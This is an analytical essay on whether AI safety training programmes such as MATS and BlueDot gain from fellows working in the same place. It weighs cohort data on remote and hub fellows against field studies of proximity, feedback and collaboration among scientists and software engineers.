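Lightcone Infrastructure ran a shared office in Berkeley before it opened Lighthaven, and closed it in March 2023 over a more basic doubt. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone were no longer confident that helping the surrounding community grow did more good than harm, partly because they thought that community had helped the leading AI companies speed up AI development. Their doubt was not about whether the office helped its members. What people work on matters more when an office makes them more effective, and the same is true of a good online course.

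Distributed programmes have also come to the Bay Area. BlueDot, the largest online provider, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. That summer it held a four-day residential experiment for 24 people at Lighthaven, described in BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* now lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco that includes flights, housing and food. BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, also mentors at MATS. BlueDot seems to have decided that it is worth flying people in when they are ready to work on AI safety full-time.

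## Whether the benefit depends on being in the same place

BlueDot's decision to fly people in doesn't show that meeting in person helps, since BlueDot could be wrong. Alumni rated their peers highly, but they had no online version of the same cohort to compare. A fair test would give two groups of similar fellows the same mentors, peers, money and staff support, and vary only whether they shared a building. MATS's retrospectives contain only looser comparisons, though researchers have run better ones on other kinds of workers.

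### Remote fellows in the main phase

Rocket and colleagues made the most direct comparison at MATS in winter 2023-24, when the five remote fellows reported gaining fewer contacts than the other 58. In the previous cohort, the number of contacts fellows gained had a standard deviation of 6.2. If the winter fellows varied as much, the average gap between the two groups would have to be nearly six contacts before chance became an unlikely explanation. The median fellow gained only five, so the gap could have been due to chance even if the remote fellows had made no new contacts.

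The comparison would be hard to interpret even with more people. One problem is the selection effect in who gets a remote place, and another is that some of the 58 attended in person for only part of the programme. Remote fellows may also have known fewer people in their own cohort, whose members counted as contacts. Better online introductions might fix that without anyone having to move to Berkeley.

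Summer 2023 offered a better opportunity to compare remote and in-person fellows, since ten of the 60 were remote, but MATS published fellows' ratings, contacts and mentor assessments only as totals for the whole cohort. Fellows rated the 11 in-person seminars 0.9 points higher out of 10 than the 11 remote ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. MATS cautioned that speakers who live near Berkeley may differ from those who don't, and that fellows chose which talks to attend. Because most of the audience was together in Berkeley for both formats, this is evidence about having the speaker in the room.

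One fellow that summer said that without MATS they would have worked remotely with the same mentor, "doing the same thing but in a much worse environment", and doubted they would have achieved much. Another said fellows talked to each other about research all day, and guessed that this had made them about three times better at revising their research plans. These are only two people's guesses, but the first is more informative than most ratings because it holds the mentor constant and so comes close to isolating the effect of location.

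MATS also noticed that fellows who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organisation that summer tended to attribute more of the programme's value to mentorship. MATS took this to mean that people with connections in the field gained less from their peers and from being in Berkeley. If that is right, a hub is most valuable to people who arrive knowing nobody in the field, and an average over the whole cohort will understate its benefit to them.

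### The spring 2024 extension

The extension phase in spring 2024 looks like a much more promising comparison, because about 20 of its 36 fellows were based in hubs and 16 worked remotely. All of them had already passed the same admissions process and completed the main phase.

About 75% of the fellows, or about 27 people, published their research in some form, whether as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS did not report how many of them were remote, so the total is compatible with a large advantage for either remote fellows or those with a place in a hub. If all 20 fellows with a place in a hub published, then seven of the 16 remote fellows did too, or 44%. If all 16 remote fellows published, then 11 of the 20 in hubs did, or 55%.

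It at least shows that a cohort can be nearly half remote and still produce a good deal of research. But nearly all these fellows had spent the previous ten weeks in Berkeley, where they chose their projects and met their collaborators, so their record is weak evidence of how a programme that is remote from the first day would do.

The office and remote groups also overlapped in practice. The attendance figures for LISA fit a group of 12 in which seven people came regularly and two hardly at all, and some "remote" fellows had access to FAR Labs or Constellation. Comparing fellows by official location would therefore count some who worked at home as office workers and some who worked in an office as remote, which would make any real effect of the office look smaller.

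Besides office space, London fellows had visits to Google DeepMind, weekly talks and, in some cases, a more convenient time zone for working with their mentor. If they had published more than the remote fellows, any of these could have been the reason. Differences between the two groups could also have been the reason, since people who stayed away because of a visa or family may have had more or less time for research than those who moved.

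Some extension fellows felt more isolated than they had in the main phase, or missed its collaborative energy. Remote work may not be the reason, since the extension gives all fellows less structure and less of their mentors' time. Most of the 16 people who answered the end-of-phase survey had been at LISA, so some of the isolated fellows may have had an office full of colleagues. The fellows' advice to later cohorts also suggests this, since it included approaching people at the hub even if that meant "awkwardly walking up to them". They advised those who planned to work remotely to choose their surroundings carefully and to consider at least visiting London or Berkeley.

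MATS describes a case from this period in which some new fellows were extending a former fellow's research without knowing that person. An early introduction could have saved them several weeks. A hub should prevent this kind of waste, but an email from someone who knew about both projects would have prevented it too. MATS thought such introductions were feasible when one research manager handled both projects, but difficult across whole cohorts.

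### How researchers find collaborators

The best experiment on how scientists meet collaborators took place at Harvard in 2012. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues studied researchers who wanted grants for medical imaging projects. Each applicant had to attend one of three evening events, and each application needed at least two people. The organisers randomly assigned 402 participants to 12 rooms, where they spent 90 minutes presenting posters of their ideas and looking at other people's. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so they could also approach people from other rooms.

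Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to later apply for a grant together than pairs who had been in different rooms (0.28% versus 0.16%). The estimate is imprecise, and it was statistically significant at the 5% level in only some versions of the analysis. The absolute effect is also small. A room of 35 people contains 595 possible pairs, so the meeting produced less than one extra joint application per room. Still, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 90 minutes in the same room had about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital.

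The Harvard researchers already worked for the same university system, in the same area, and could look one another up in an online directory, yet many potential partners had not found each other. For MATS, this suggests that living in Berkeley is less useful for meeting collaborators than a well-organised session with the right people. It doesn't show that the session has to be in person, because nobody at Harvard was assigned to a video version.

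Time together also seems to matter at conferences. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) found that pairs of scientists who went on to work together had spent 63% more effective time interacting at the conference than pairs who did not. Because people may seek out those they already want to work with, the paper also compared one conference's actual schedule with other schedules it could have used. The results suggested that being put in the same small group itself helped create the teams.

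Longer proximity may have a larger effect. *Proximity Matters* (2024), a paper about collaboration in AI research, cites a 2018 study by Catalini in which co-location made researchers 3.5 times as likely to publish together. But Boudreau and colleagues point to evidence that scientists can carry out a project at a distance once they have found each other, and suggest that finding each other depends more on meeting face to face.

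### Feedback from people nearby

Most of what fellows say they get from their peers is help with work already under way. The strongest recent evidence on that kind of help comes from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2025), a study of software engineers at a large online retailer, who must have a colleague review their code before it goes live. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked at home. If sitting together had been causing engineers to get more feedback, the gap in feedback between the two kinds of team should then have shrunk.

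The gap in feedback narrowed after the offices closed. Across 1,055 engineers and 174,014 review comments, engineers on one-building teams had been getting 23.9% more comments on each piece of code than those on multi-building teams. After the closures, they got only 7.1% more. Adjusting for differences between individual engineers, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity reduced feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per piece of code. Comments from people outside the team showed no similar change, which counts against the idea that engineers on one-building teams had just needed more help before the pandemic. Comments of the kind that outside engineers considered helpful fell by more than the average, so the lost feedback was not mostly trivial.

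The engineers were 29 years old on average and had been at the company for 16 months. New and young engineers lost the most feedback, and women lost far more than men, partly because women asked fewer people for comments when they couldn't ask in person. Engineers who sat together also asked more follow-up questions online. Talking face to face seems to have encouraged written feedback instead of replacing it.

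Sitting together led experienced engineers to give more feedback, but it had no significant effect on how much less experienced engineers gave. Most MATS fellows are newcomers, so this evidence gives more support to working near a mentor, or near the established researchers at LISA, than to filling an office with fellows. However, some fellows have doctorates or years of engineering experience and could act as senior colleagues to the others.

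Giving feedback also took up the senior engineers' time. Before the closures, those on one-building teams completed 0.76 fewer pieces of code a month than those on split teams, at a company where the typical engineer completed about two. If mentors' time is the scarcest resource in AI safety training, seating mentors beside fellows uses more of it. That could still be worthwhile, but a survey of fellows would measure only the benefit to them, not the time their mentors lose.

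Teams separated by a ten-minute walk exchanged no more feedback than teams spread across several states. Emanuel and colleagues also cite research on start-ups in a shared office, which were more likely to adopt one another's innovations only if they sat within 65 feet of each other. A fellow who works in a shared office therefore doesn't necessarily have contact with every organisation there.

Teammates in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback when even one colleague worked in another building. One likely reason is that the team moved its short daily meetings online to include that person, and lost the conversations before and after. If the same happens at MATS, a remote fellow or mentor makes the office less useful to the rest of the stream. Comparing remote and in-person fellows on that stream would then underestimate the value of having everyone together.

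Emanuel and colleagues made a second comparison when the company later asked staff to return to the office. At first it encouraged two days a week, but engineers averaged only 0.6, and there was no clear effect. It then required three days, and average attendance rose to 1.9. Engineers whose whole team was based at the same office became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, relative to those on distributed teams. The overall rate was 3.5%. They also produced 11.7% less code. The gains in quality came mainly from newer and younger engineers, and the fall in output came from experienced ones.

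These engineers were not randomly assigned to teams, and the teams in the second comparison differed more in age and experience than those in the first. But both comparisons showed effects in the same direction, concentrated among the people one would expect to have the most to learn.

### Brainstorming by video and hybrid work

Proximity may also help people think of ideas. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned pairs to brainstorm either in person or by video. Axios' *The cost of Zoom* (2022) reports that more than 600 people took part in the laboratory version, and that pairs in the same room had more ideas and more creative ones. Brucks and Levav then repeated the experiment with 1,490 engineers at a multinational company with sites in five countries. According to Stanford GSB, Levav's business school, the in-person pairs produced about 15% more ideas, and their ideas were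 more varied.

Pairs who met by video chose among their ideas as well as pairs who met in person, and possibly better. Scientific American reports that among the company's engineers, the final ideas were equally good whether pairs met by video or in person. This weakens the case for being in person even at the start of a fellowship, when fellows are looking for projects, because a fellow needs one good project more than a long list of possible ones. But the pairs worked on a single short task, whereas a researcher may find a discarded idea useful months later.

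In *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) report a trial of hybrid work among 1,612 graduates at the Chinese travel company Trip.com. For six months, those with odd-numbered birthdays could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in all five days. Hybrid work cut the quit rate by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%. The researchers found no difference between the groups in performance reviews or promotions over two years, or in how much code the engineers wrote.

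This is the best-designed of the workplace studies and the least like MATS. The employees were typically in their mid-30s and had been at the company for 6.4 years on average, so most had already learned the job and knew whom to ask. The hybrid group still spent three days a week in the office, with teams seated together. The trial also compared how much code employees wrote, in lines, but not the quality of the code, where Emanuel and colleagues found the benefit of proximity. Trip.com offered hybrid work to everyone after the six-month trial, so the later reviews and promotions don't measure the effect of two years of hybrid work.

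### Twelve weeks together or a few days

The retailer's engineers are the closest match for MATS fellows. They were young, fairly new to their work and relied on technical feedback from people who knew more. Fellows on the same stream are similar to a team of these engineers, particularly if they work on a joint project. The cohort as a whole is less similar, because a fellow studying biosecurity policy doesn't have to review the code of someone studying neural networks, and may not be able to.

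A cheaper programme might bring fellows together for a week to meet and choose projects, then send them home. The Harvard experiment supports the opening week, since 90 minutes was enough to create some new partnerships. Sending fellows home looks less promising, because the retailer's one-building teams lost most of their advantage in feedback when the offices closed, even though they already knew each other well. An opening week would probably give fellows people to contact, but not the habit of criticising each other's work every day.

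The skills engineers had learned lasted longer than the extra feedback. More than a year after the closures, those who had been on one-building teams were still introducing fewer bugs, and the others took years to catch up. This gives some support to MATS's order of in-person training first and more independent work later, wherever the fellow prefers. However, the engineers who had spent the most months on one-building teams benefited most, and many had spent far longer than 12 weeks.

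Nothing in these studies suggests that fellows need to be together five days a week, let alone live together. At the retailer, code quality improved with an average of about two days a week in the office, and Trip.com's staff did as well on three days as on five. But a hybrid week saves a fellowship very little money, because fellows who come in two days a week still need a visa, a flight and a room in Berkeley.
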